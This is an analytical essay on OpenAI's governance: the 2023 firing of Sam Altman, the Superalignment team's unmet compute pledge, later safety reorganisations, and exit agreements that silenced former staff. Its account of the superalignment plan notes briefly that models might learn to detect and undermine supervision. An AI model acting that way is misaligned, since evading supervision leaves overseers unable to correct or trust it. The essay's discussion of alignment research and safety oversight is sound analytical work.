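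OpenAI's lawyers hinted at a similar theory two years later. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for the company, asked Sutskever about a chain of connections: Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, Open Philanthropy with Karnofsky, and Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei, who worked at Anthropic with her brother Dario. Sutskever had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's link to Open Philanthropy but accepted the family ties. Eddy then asked whether Karnofsky was also associated with Anthropic. He had joined the company in 2025, more than a year after the firing.

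Some facts supported the theory. Two of the four directors who voted for the firing had ties to the movement. One of them, Toner, had just published a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, and within two days of the firing the board was discussing a merger with Anthropic. Toner had also told OpenAI's executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. Staff repeated the remark in their letter, and many readers thought it sounded fanatical.

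But the six-member board needed four votes to fire Altman, and effective altruists had two. The main evidence against him came from Sutskever and Mira Murati. Sutskever told the jury that he had spent about a year gathering evidence, RTÉ reported. The directors then made Murati interim chief executive, which would be an odd choice if effective altruists were trying to seize the company, since she had no role in their movement and soon worked to bring Altman back.

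The way the directors gave up also makes a plot seem unlikely. In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that the board agreed to restore Altman and dissolve itself after almost all the employees threatened to leave. If the directors had wanted to destroy OpenAI, they only had to refuse. He took this as proof that they had acted in good faith, and thought that people who quoted Toner's remark against her on X had not.

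The evidence suggests that two effective altruists joined a revolt that OpenAI's chief scientist had long wanted, not that the effective altruism movement took over the company. Their beliefs probably made them more willing to act, because they took seriously the idea that a company building AGI needed a chief executive its board could trust.

### Toner's paper and Altman's attempt to remove her

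In October 2023 CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, which Toner had written with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. The paper asks how governments and companies can make others believe what they say about their intentions for AI. Because anyone can claim good intentions, it looks for "costly signals", meaning promises or actions that leave anyone who later backs out worse off. For example, a laboratory that holds back a finished product gives up revenue and attention, which a laboratory only pretending to be cautious would be less willing to do.

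Anthropic was their example of this. It had delayed the release of its chatbot, Claude, and they read the delay as a sign that it wanted to avoid the frantic corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. They gave OpenAI credit for publishing a system card, or safety report, with GPT-4, but thought the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had drowned out the message. They listed other criticisms of OpenAI, over copyright, the working conditions of its data labellers, and how easily users could get around its safety controls.

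Altman called Toner to complain about the paper. He reportedly told her that it could cause problems because the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was investigating how OpenAI collected data. He then tried to have her removed from the board, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI board member calls for audits of top AI companies*.

Sutskever was at first sympathetic to Altman, but within weeks he voted with Toner to fire him. He testified that he had discussed Toner's departure with Altman and had "at least at one point" supported it. He no longer remembered what she had criticised in her article, only that she had praised Anthropic, and he thought it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director to publish such an article.

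His objection was reasonable. Directors normally raise their criticisms in the boardroom, and Toner had published a comparison that favoured a competitor co-founded by her predecessor's wife. But her job at CSET was to write about AI policy, and OpenAI knew that when it appointed her. The nonprofit's duty was to humanity, so a director who thought a competitor had behaved more responsibly was not obviously disloyal for writing that.

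The way Altman tried to remove Toner became a bigger issue than the paper. In May 2024 she said that he had lied to other directors to push her out. If so, he gave the board a new example of the conduct Sutskever was already complaining about. He also gave the independent directors a reason to hurry, because replacing Toner with an ally would have split the board three against three and eliminated the majority Sutskever had waited for.

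### The disputed talks with Anthropic

Everyone agrees that the board and Anthropic's leaders held a call about a merger on the weekend after the firing, but they dispute who arranged it and who liked the idea. Drew, in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, led with Anthropic's initial "excitement". But the more damaging part of Sutskever's testimony was his recollection that Toner was the director most supportive of a merger and that none of the others opposed it.

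Soon after the deposition came out, Toner publicly denied that she had arranged the board's call with Anthropic. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition* quotes her as writing, "I wasn't the one who made the board <> Anthropic call happen". She also disagreed that any director other than Sutskever had supported a merger, evidently meaning that the others, like him, had not. According to the same article, Sutskever identified her as the person who suggested the merger, but he did not go that far. He did not know who had approached whom, and he could not definitely remember anyone arguing for the deal.

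Sutskever, unlike Toner, was under oath, but he was recalling a few chaotic days from two years before and hedged nearly every answer on the subject. The press reported in November 2023 that the board had approached Dario Amodei about a merger and the chief executive's job, and that he had declined. Toner's denial is compatible with those reports if another director approached him.

Even by Sutskever's account, the talks came after the dismissal and were extremely brief. He had heard speculation that Anthropic had contacted directors that month, but knew of nothing definite. Brockman and three senior researchers had already resigned, and investors were pressing for Altman's return, so the board had an obvious reason to look elsewhere for new leadership. OpenAI's Charter allowed it to join forces with a safety-conscious rival, though only one close to AGI. Still, the directors should have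 seen that a deal with Anthropic would look bad, given Toner's paper and her connection to Karnofsky.

### What the firing cost the movement

Effective altruism was already in trouble in Silicon Valley when the board fired Sam Altman. Fifteen days earlier, a jury had found Sam Bankman-Fried, once the movement's most famous donor, guilty of fraud over the collapse of his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. Later that November, Scott Alexander, who had criticised OpenAI's founding plan in 2015, complained that people on social media talked as if effective altruists had done nothing except endorse Bankman-Fried and bungle a corporate coup at OpenAI.

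Critics of the firing had different reasons. Khosla objected to the ideas behind it. OpenAI's employees wrote in their letter that the directors lacked the competence to oversee the company, and the IMD commentary found "an air of desperate amateurishness" in the whole affair, in which OpenAI went through two interim chief executives in a few days. Someone could think the directors incompetent without thinking concern about AI was foolish, but people tended to treat the two criticisms as one. Those who already thought AI risk was a cult belief now had an example of believers nearly wrecking a successful company.

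The usual view inside the safety community was that the directors had been right to act but had done it badly. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz saw Altman's move against Toner as a fight for control of the board, but faulted the directors for failing to explain themselves. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder, funds AI safety work and had led Anthropic's first funding round. He said the crisis had exposed the fragility of voluntary governance schemes inspired by effective altruism, and that the world should not rely on them.

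Others asked why the community had gained so little from its place on the board. One commenter argued that $30 million for a seat at what became the leading AI company had not been such a bad deal, but that losing the seat destroyed its value. At the start of 2023, about half the board had seemed to be on the side of AI safety, and a year later nobody was. The commenter was surprised that the community had not fought harder to keep its seats, but conceded that the effort may have been doomed if Altman could always take the company elsewhere.

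The complaint about silence is the hardest to answer. Even if the directors wanted to protect Murati as a source, they could have told the public what they knew firsthand, such as that they had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media and that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. A few such examples on the first day might not have persuaded employees with a tender offer at stake, but they would have given everyone else evidence to weigh against the claim that the firing was a "coup".

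### The exchange in *The Economist*

Toner and McCauley defended the decision to fire Altman in *The Economist* in May 2024, six months after they had left the board. According to Business Insider, they wrote that senior leaders at OpenAI had told the board that Altman cultivated "a toxic culture of lying". Toner and McCauley also said he had undermined the board's oversight.

Their main argument was that AI companies need government oversight. OpenAI had tested whether a company under pressure to make profits could still govern itself for the public good, and they concluded that it could not. "Without external oversight, this kind of self-regulation will end up unenforceable," they wrote, as quoted in TIME (2024). Their conclusion is plausible, since few AI companies have given an independent board as much formal power as OpenAI did. But critics could fairly reply that one rushed dismissal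 by inexperienced directors is weak evidence about what a better-prepared board could have done.

Toner gave more detail that week on the podcast *The TED AI Show*, where she made her claims about the start-up fund and OpenAI's safety processes. She said Altman could always offer an innocent explanation for any one incident, but after years of such incidents the four directors no longer believed what he told them. This account explains why the board never cited a single decisive offence. It also makes the case harder to check, because outsiders have to trust the directors' judgement that the incidents formed a pattern.

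Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board in the settlement, disputed the women's account in *The Economist* within days. They pointed out that both women had given "ample input" to the WilmerHale review, which had rejected the idea that a safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman. They said they had found him "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact, as Business Insider reported in *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024). They regretted that Toner kept returning to matters the review had examined. They also said that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months.

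Much of this did not address the women's main criticism. The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members* summed up that criticism as being about Altman's personality, which they thought unfit for a company with so much potential influence. A finding that product safety had not driven the dismissal does not answer that. Taylor and Summers also did not deny that the old board had learned of ChatGPT from social media. They explained why the launch had seemed minor at the time, which is a fair defence of releasing it but a weaker defence of not telling the directors. Their experience of Altman deserves some weight, though he had strong reason to be forthcoming with a new board that was having him investigated for most of that time.

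### What later evidence did for their reputations

A jury heard Toner and McCauley's account in May 2026, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit. Doubts about Altman's honesty dominated the day jurors heard from both women, according to *OpenAI CEO's integrity challenged in US trial over charitable breach claims* (Swift, 2026). The Mendocino Voice described McCauley, who appeared in a recorded deposition, as nervous and at times halting. When Musk's lawyer cross-examined Altman, he listed four people who had testified that Altman had lied to or misled them: Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley. Altman answered that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree, The Mendocino Voice reported.

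CBS News reported that one of the most popular jokes about Altman came from a text exchange during his brief removal. He asked Murati whether things were "directionally good or bad", and she replied, "Sam this is very bad."

The jury deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). OpenAI can say that it won, but the jury never ruled on who was telling the truth, so the verdict neither upheld the directors' accusations against Altman nor cleared him of them.

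Toner's career recovered quickly, at least in Washington. TIME reported that by September 2024 more senior officials had asked for her views than in any previous year. She argued in a TED talk for reporting AI incidents in a similar way to plane crashes. CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025) announced that she would lead the centre from September 2, 2025, and quoted a Georgetown dean who called her "instrumental in building CSET from the ground up". She testified to a House subcommittee in May 2025 and to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026, and her title no longer includes "interim". This is good evidence that policymakers take her seriously, but weaker evidence that she was right about Altman, since she had worked at CSET for almost five years before the firing and Open Philanthropy had paid to set it up. McCauley has been much less visible.

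Later evidence supports Toner and McCauley's complaint that Altman was not candid. In November 2023 a sceptic could dismiss it as a cover for ideology. By the end of the trial, former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and former technology chief Mira Murati, neither of them an effective altruist, had made similar complaints under oath. Their accounts are not fully independent, because Sutskever relied heavily on Murati, but Toner and McCauley also described their own experiences as directors.

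The directors have much less claim to vindication on the decision to fire Altman. Nothing that has come out since shows that he was about to release a dangerous system, or that removing him without warning was the best way to deal with a chief executive they distrusted. Murati shared their low opinion of his honesty and still wanted him back. If the directors had checked Sutskever's claims and prepared an explanation they could publish, they might still have lost to Microsoft and the staff, but it would have been much harder to portray them as conspirators.

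## The superalignment team and its promised computing power

When Ilya Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, he was also co-leading the Superalignment team, which OpenAI presented as its answer to the long-term dangers of AI. OpenAI had announced the team four months earlier, set a deadline for its work and pledged a fifth of the company's computing power to the problem. This gave people who doubted OpenAI's priorities specific commitments to examine. By the end of May 2024, both of the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved it.

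### The plan of July 2023

Sutskever and Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, wrote in the company's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that superintelligence, or AI much smarter than people, could arrive within the decade and might lead to human extinction. OpenAI did not know how to control such a system. The two would lead a team that aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported Leike's statement that most of the existing alignment team had joined it.

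The main difficulty was supervision. OpenAI relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. If a model writes a program that nobody can understand, the raters can only reward what looks right.

Leike and Sutskever planned to build an automated alignment researcher, about as capable as a human one, that would take over much of the work. They would then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its efforts and align stronger systems step by step. To train the automated researcher, they would have AI models help people judge tasks that were too hard to judge unaided, and study how a model applies what it learned from those judgements to tasks nobody can check. They would then automate the search for bad behaviour and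 for warning signs inside the model. Finally, they would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether their methods detected them.

The plan's obvious weakness was that somebody had to trust the first automated researcher before giving it the alignment problem. Leike and Sutskever acknowledged in a footnote that models might learn to detect and undermine supervision. They also set a demanding standard for success, since a solution would have to convince the wider machine learning and safety community. The plan depended on compute more than on anything else, so the pledge of chips was part of the method as well as a sign of good faith.

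The *New Yorker* reported in 2026 that Altman had earlier talked about endowing a prize for alignment research, but switched to an in-house team in the spring of 2023. Leike told the magazine that the compute pledge, or the team it came with, was "a pretty effective retention tool".

### How much a fifth was

OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". "To date" means 20% of what the company had secured by July 2023. On a natural reading, OpenAI would keep that amount running on alignment for four years, while its total compute kept growing.

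If the total grows by a factor of 4.2 each year, it reaches about 311C after four years, and the pledged 0.2C is about 0.06 percent of it. If the total grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, it reaches about 39C, and the pledge is about 0.5 percent of it.

| Years after July 2023 | Total at 4.2 times a year | Pledge as a share | Total at 2.5 times a year | Pledge as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | 20% | C | 20% |
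| 1 | 4.2C | 4.8% | 2.5C | 8% |
| 2 | 17.6C | 1.1% | 6.3C | 3.2% |
| 3 | 74C | 0.3% | 15.6C | 1.3% |
| 4 | 311C | 0.06% | 39C | 0.5% |

Both growth rates are assumptions. But at any plausible rate, what sounded like a permanent fifth of OpenAI's computing power would have become a small share of it well before the deadline. It was still a serious offer in 2023, potentially worth more than a billion dollars according to the *New Yorker*.

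The wording also allowed less generous readings. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team who said OpenAI never explained how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

Some outsiders thought the pledge was much more generous. The South China Morning Post described it as a fifth of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", omitting "to date". If the pledge had covered a fifth of everything the company would acquire by 2027, it would have been about 300 times as large in the final year at the faster growth rate. OpenAI's wording rules out this reading, but the company chose a phrase that was easy to misread in its favour.

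OpenAI promised the compute to "the problem of superintelligence alignment" and said it expected many teams to contribute, so it could also have counted work done outside the Superalignment team towards the total.

### What the team received

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. The team's chips came out of the company's ordinary budget, which managers reset every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budgets, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. The same people said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals and that Mira Murati was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions.

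Two years later, the *New Yorker* reported how much compute the team had actually received, in passages that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it put the figure at 1 to 2 percent of the company's total. One researcher said that most of this was on the oldest cluster, "with the worst chips". When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it reserved better hardware for work that made money.

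By May 2024, ten months after the announcement, a fifth of C would have been about 6 percent of OpenAI's compute at the faster growth rate and about 9 percent at the slower one. The team's reported share was far below that. If the promise meant 5 percent a year, however, the share due by then would have been only about 1.5 to 2.3 percent, so OpenAI could argue that it was not far short. If it had planned to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, it had not yet broken its promise. But a promise that allowed OpenAI to provide almost nothing for three years would hardly have reassured anyone in 2023, and Murati's reported reply does not suggest that there was a plan to catch up.

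The complaint about old chips is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI had promised a share of the hardware it had in 2023, which was bound to age. The evidence about how much computing power the team received is stronger. Most of it comes from anonymous sources, and Kahn and the *New Yorker* may have spoken to some of the same people, but Leike complained publicly about compute under his own name. Some of Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs or vested equity.

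Five sources said the team's trouble getting computing power grew worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman, while one said it had been there from the start. Sutskever never returned to work after November 2023, and the team lost the only member with enough standing to win arguments over chips. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said a shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

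### Leike's resignation and OpenAI's answer

Sutskever's departure became official in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. Leike explained why in a thread on X on May 17. He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get compute. "Safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products," he wrote, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*. He thought OpenAI should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, including their security, monitoring and effects on society, and he worried that it was not on course to do so.

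Altman and Greg Brockman replied the next day. They thanked Leike and said OpenAI had to keep "elevating" its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They said they were not sure when future models would meet the company's safety bar, and that it was fine if this delayed releases. They also emphasised close testing of the models OpenAI was building and "harmony of safety and capabilities". This was a coherent view of how to make AI safe, and many researchers share it. In the passages that Kahn and Axios quoted, Altman and Brockman did not mention the 20 percent or offer a new figure.

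The law professor Peter Salib drew the harshest conclusion in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024). He argued that researchers who feared AI had nowhere better to work on the problem than OpenAI, so they would leave only if the company had clearly abandoned its commitment. He also thought it wildly irresponsible for OpenAI to close the team ten months after calling the problem it worked on a threat to humanity, whatever the company had learned since.

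The resignations prove less than Salib thought. Leike joined Anthropic the same month, so he did have another place to do the work. Sutskever had tried and failed to remove the chief executive, which at most companies would usually end a person's employment. OpenAI's failure to provide the promised computing power is better evidence of its priorities than the departures, because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives for leaving.

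### What took the team's place

OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it would reassign them, and moved their work into its wider research organisation. Later that month it created a Safety and Security Committee. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) lists the members as Altman, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. They had 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards before making recommendations to the full board. The Information pointed out that the four made up half of that board, and that Altman was the chief executive whose decisions they would be examining. He left the committee in September 2024, and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, became its chair. This removed the most obvious conflict of interest, but a committee of directors that oversees decisions could not do the research the Superalignment team had been set up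 to do.

Two more teams with long-term work closed over the next two years. AGI Readiness, which advised OpenAI on how prepared the company and the world were for more powerful AI, ended in October 2024 when its head, Miles Brundage, left. Quartz reported that the team's economists went to work for OpenAI's chief economist and that the company reassigned the others. Brundage wrote as he left that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready, according to NBC DFW.

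The other was Mission Alignment, which OpenAI closed in early 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* explained that OpenAI had created the team in September 2024 to promote the company's mission of making sure that AGI benefits everyone. Gizmodo mistook it for the successor to Superalignment, an easy mistake given its name. OpenAI transferred the team's seven employees to other teams. The company lost an internal advocate for its mission, but probably very little technical research. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and resigned five months later.

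Preparedness, which tested models for dangerous abilities before release, was the closest thing OpenAI still had to a dedicated team for catastrophic risk. It worked on more immediate problems than Superalignment had, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Its leadership kept changing. Aleksander Mądry set up the team in 2023 and moved to other research in July 2024, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had stepped down by April 2025, and OpenAI was advertising for a new head that December.

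In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* quotes Altman calling him "by far the best candidate" and Scandinaro warning of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm". Hiring a safety specialist from a competitor known for caution was a good sign.

The arrangement lasted about six months. In July, OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who took the new post of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), this was the second time in less than two years that the company had put safety under a research leader. The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. Citing that newspaper, Fame Systems (2026) wrote that Scandinaro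 would now focus on the safety of self-improving AI.

OpenAI denies having disbanded the team. A spokesperson told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*) that the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The *Financial Times* had described much the same division of work, so the disagreement is mainly about whether people who work on separate subjects under the same manager still count as a team.

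### Is safety work better spread out?

OpenAI's preference for spreading safety work across the company has some expert support. Several AI safety experts told The Information in 2024 that separating the Superalignment team from the rest of the company might have been a problem all along, partly because it can set safety researchers against everyone else. People who build a model also know things about it that a separate group would learn late. Goldman (2024) wrote in *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* that many dozens of employees were still working on AI safety after the team ended.

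The objection is that most of those people have urgent work on current models. Products have release dates, and a method for controlling superintelligence may not be needed for years, so a manager responsible for both will tend to give the chips to the product. A dedicated team has the job of resisting that. Constantin made the related point that the 2026 changes gave each type of risk a separate owner, so no single team sees all the risks together.

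The Superalignment team was separate, with a famous leader and a public pledge of compute, yet by most accounts it still lost the competition for chips, so its history does not prove that a separate team is better. It lacked control of its own budget. Spreading the work across teams might have been an improvement if OpenAI had guaranteed it a set amount of compute and given someone the power to enforce that guarantee. Altman and Brockman offered no such guarantee in their published reply to Leike, and repeated changes of leadership since then make it hard for outsiders to tell who is responsible for the long-term problem.

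OpenAI has kept one part of the 2023 plan, the automated researcher, but widened its job from alignment to AI research in general. In September 2026 the company said that its models could do the work of a research "intern" and that it was making strong progress towards a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). It also admitted that it did not yet know how to safely reach AI that builds its own successors and stays aligned. Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". That was ten months before the deadline Sutskever and Leike had set. Since no other company has solved the problem either, more chips for their team might not have been enough.

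## Exit agreements that put departing employees' equity at risk

When Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, outsiders wanted to hear from others who had recently left OpenAI's safety teams, but almost none of them would talk. On May 17, the day Leike published his criticisms, the journalist Kelsey Piper offered an explanation in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024). She reported that OpenAI had departing staff sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, promising never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and broke the promise, could lose equity they had already earned. The agreements applied to people who had left OpenAI, and Jacob Hilton was still working there in 2022, when his public criticism of the company suggested that its staff could speak freely.

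### What a departing employee had to sign

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, which gave them a share of any future profits. A quarter of each grant vested, or became the employee's own, after a year, and the rest vested monthly over the next three years. The *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), OpenAI's contract for the holding company behind the units, set conditions on keeping them. Under section 7.5, OpenAI would cancel all of a departing employee's units unless the employee signed a general release of claims within 60 days, in a form OpenAI found acceptable. Employees of technology companies generally regard vested equity as no less secure than wages already paid.

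The release of claims that OpenAI (2024) gave departing employees went much further than the usual promise not to sue over past events. A new employee who read that section would have had little reason to expect this.

- In return for signing, leavers would "retain" their vested units. OpenAI offered them nothing they had not already earned.
- They promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to anyone in a way likely to harm OpenAI's reputation. A defamatory statement has to be false, but a disparaging one can be true. The promise had no end date, and it also protected OpenAI's officers, directors and investors.
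- They would "now and forever" keep the terms secret from everyone except their lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family. The promise not to criticise was one of those terms, so they could not explain their own silence.
- If they broke either promise, OpenAI could claim damages and legal costs and take back the equity.
- The offer expired after seven days, although the holding company's rules allowed 60.

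According to Vox, when a departing employee asked for another week to review the exit papers, a company representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. Another, who had asked for two more weeks, was told that not signing "could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

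Employees who signed could still lose their equity. OpenAI could remove someone as a member of the holding company if it judged in good faith that keeping them would be "materially adverse" to its interests. It could then cancel their units at its "sole and absolute discretion".

OpenAI also controlled who could sell. The company was private, so its units did not trade on a stock exchange, and holders needed its consent to transfer them. In practice, they had to wait for OpenAI to arrange a tender offer, and Section 7.9 let it decide who could take part. After one former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead told him it would exclude him from future tender offers. He would still own the units but might never be able to sell them, and OpenAI could still truthfully say that it had never taken anyone's vested equity.

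### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, resigned from OpenAI in the spring of 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He refused to sign the exit agreement. On LessWrong, a forum popular in the safety community, a user called simeon_c suggested that funders reward him for refusing, and another user asked how much money he had passed up. Kokotajlo replied that the equity was hard to value but probably made up at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. He later clarified that he meant $85 of every $100 the family would otherwise have had.

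He said he had given up his equity because he wanted to keep his "ability to criticize the company in the future". He was not yet sure what he wanted to say, and media attention scared him a bit. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined, so he could give his opinion of the company but not publish what he had learned there. But he had never promised to keep the exit terms secret, so he could publicly confirm that departing employees had to choose between their equity and their freedom to criticise OpenAI.

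In the replies, commenters argued about which kinds of secrecy were acceptable. One thought that people who had signed a confidentiality agreement with a major AI company should probably not lead AI safety organisations. Another, who had signed at least three such agreements with OpenAI, for a month's work, an event and a talk, disagreed. Promising to protect particular information is normal in business and leaves a person free to say what they think of the company. The second commenter was much more concerned about non-disparagement agreements, particularly secret ones, because others might take the signer's silence as approval.

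A third suggested paying for a lawsuit against OpenAI instead of compensating Kokotajlo. If a court ruled that OpenAI could not cancel vested equity, every former employee would benefit.

### What Altman said he knew

In its first response, OpenAI told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources understood this as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

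Altman apologised on X the next day. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation" but said OpenAI had never used it. He wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have," and called it one of the few times he had been genuinely embarrassed running OpenAI. He said his team had already been fixing the paperwork for about a month.

On May 22 Piper published a second report, this one supported by documents. Altman had signed the holding company's agreement on April 10, 2023, and all three signatures on its last page were his. Jason Kwon, as general counsel, and Diane Yoon, the head of personnel, had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign the release in order to keep vested units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release. In a leaked message to staff, Kwon acknowledged that the provision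 dated from 2019. He wrote that the team had caught it about a month earlier and that the delay "is on me".

Gizmodo concluded that the documents suggested Altman knew about the cancellation clause. His signatures are weaker evidence than that conclusion implies, because chief executives often sign long contracts without reading every clause, and this one is on page 51. But OpenAI's staff used the clause. They cited it to departing employees who asked for more time, and somebody at the company devised a different threat when a departing employee resisted. If nobody told Altman, he did not know how his company was treating some of the people best placed to warn the public about it. Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the agreement without Altman knowing, and OpenAI did not directly answer.

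Kwon's explanation has a similar problem. He described the provision as something his team had to discover, but he had signed a letter that stated it in one plain sentence. Six months earlier, the old board had accused Altman of not being candid. People who had doubted that charge could now compare Altman's account with the documents.

### The release of former staff

In its reply to the second report, OpenAI also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing ones, unless OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise the employee. It said it was "incredibly sorry" to be making the change only now. It began to notify people the next day. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past employees. OpenAI also promised not to cancel vested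 units "regardless of whether you executed the agreement", which covered Kokotajlo as well.

Outsiders could not easily check who had been released from the agreements. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post published soon afterwards, estimated that more than 500 people might have signed them. Only five had publicly reported their release. The post proposed a method based on "warrant canaries", in which a company states that it has never received a secret government order for customer data and deletes the statement if it receives one. If former employees who were free to speak said so, the silence of the others would be some evidence that they were still bound.

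Piper replied in the comments that she was "quite confident" OpenAI had released nearly everyone whose agreement was not mutual. About half a dozen former employees she had interviewed earlier told her they had been released, and nobody had told her otherwise. People who had signed before 2019 sometimes had to email OpenAI and ask.

One of them, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, explained why so few had spoken up. OpenAI had released this person from the promise not to criticise the company but not from the promise of secrecy, so even announcing the release might have broken the contract. The former employee asked OpenAI for permission to talk about the release and received it.

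Some legal uncertainty remained. Beth Barnes, head of research at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models' capabilities and risks, had received her release by email, but she pointed out that the original agreement allowed changes only in writing signed by both sides. OpenAI had also not promised to let critics take part in tender offers. It told Vox only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change.

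Still, OpenAI deserves some credit for dropping the main threat within a week of Piper's first report and probably freeing most of the people it had silenced. But it could have done so at any time in the previous five years, and a job board used by the safety community later warned applicants about these practices.

### What silence is evidence of

Before May 2024, an outsider could reasonably take some comfort when employees left OpenAI quietly, because if the company had been behaving recklessly, some of them would presumably have said so. The secret exit agreements undermined that inference.

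Suppose 200 people leave a company and 100 of them have grave concerns about it. Before hearing anything, an outsider should put the chance that any one leaver is concerned at 50 percent. If everyone is free to speak, perhaps 40 of the concerned leavers and 95 of the unconcerned ones stay silent. The chance that a silent leaver is concerned then falls to 40 in 135, or about 30 percent.

Now suppose the company makes everyone promise not to criticise it, and 95 of the concerned leavers and 99 of the others stay silent. Of these 194 silent people, 95 are concerned, or about 49 percent, so the outsider learns almost nothing from their silence.

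The gap widens when outsiders use several departures to judge the same question, such as whether a company has a serious problem that all its safety researchers would know about. If five of those researchers leave, each decides independently whether to speak, and all stay silent, outsiders' estimate of the probability that the problem exists would fall from 50 percent to about 1 percent without the agreement, but only to about 45 percent with it.

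Outsiders who know that a former employee has agreed not to criticize a company can take that into account when the person says nothing critical. OpenAI's secrecy clause kept outsiders from knowing this, so they may have believed that former employees were free to criticize the company when they were not. When they learned of the agreements, they had to reconsider what they had concluded from years of polite departure statements.

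Outsiders can learn little from departing employees' farewell messages. When Sutskever resigned in May 2024, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial". Less than a year earlier, he had compiled his memo accusing Altman of lying. He may have had several reasons to be polite, but outsiders could not have guessed from his farewell that he had made such an accusation.

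The agreement may have silenced fewer people than the invented figures imply. Barnes said it had never occurred to her that she could lose her equity for criticising OpenAI, and she had assumed the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. She thought stronger pressures came from ordinary confidentiality agreements, the fear that a laboratory would stop cooperating or make life harder for friends who still worked there, and the wish to be a neutral expert. Hilton, who had been under one of the agreements, suggested that some people might not have noticed the clause when they signed.

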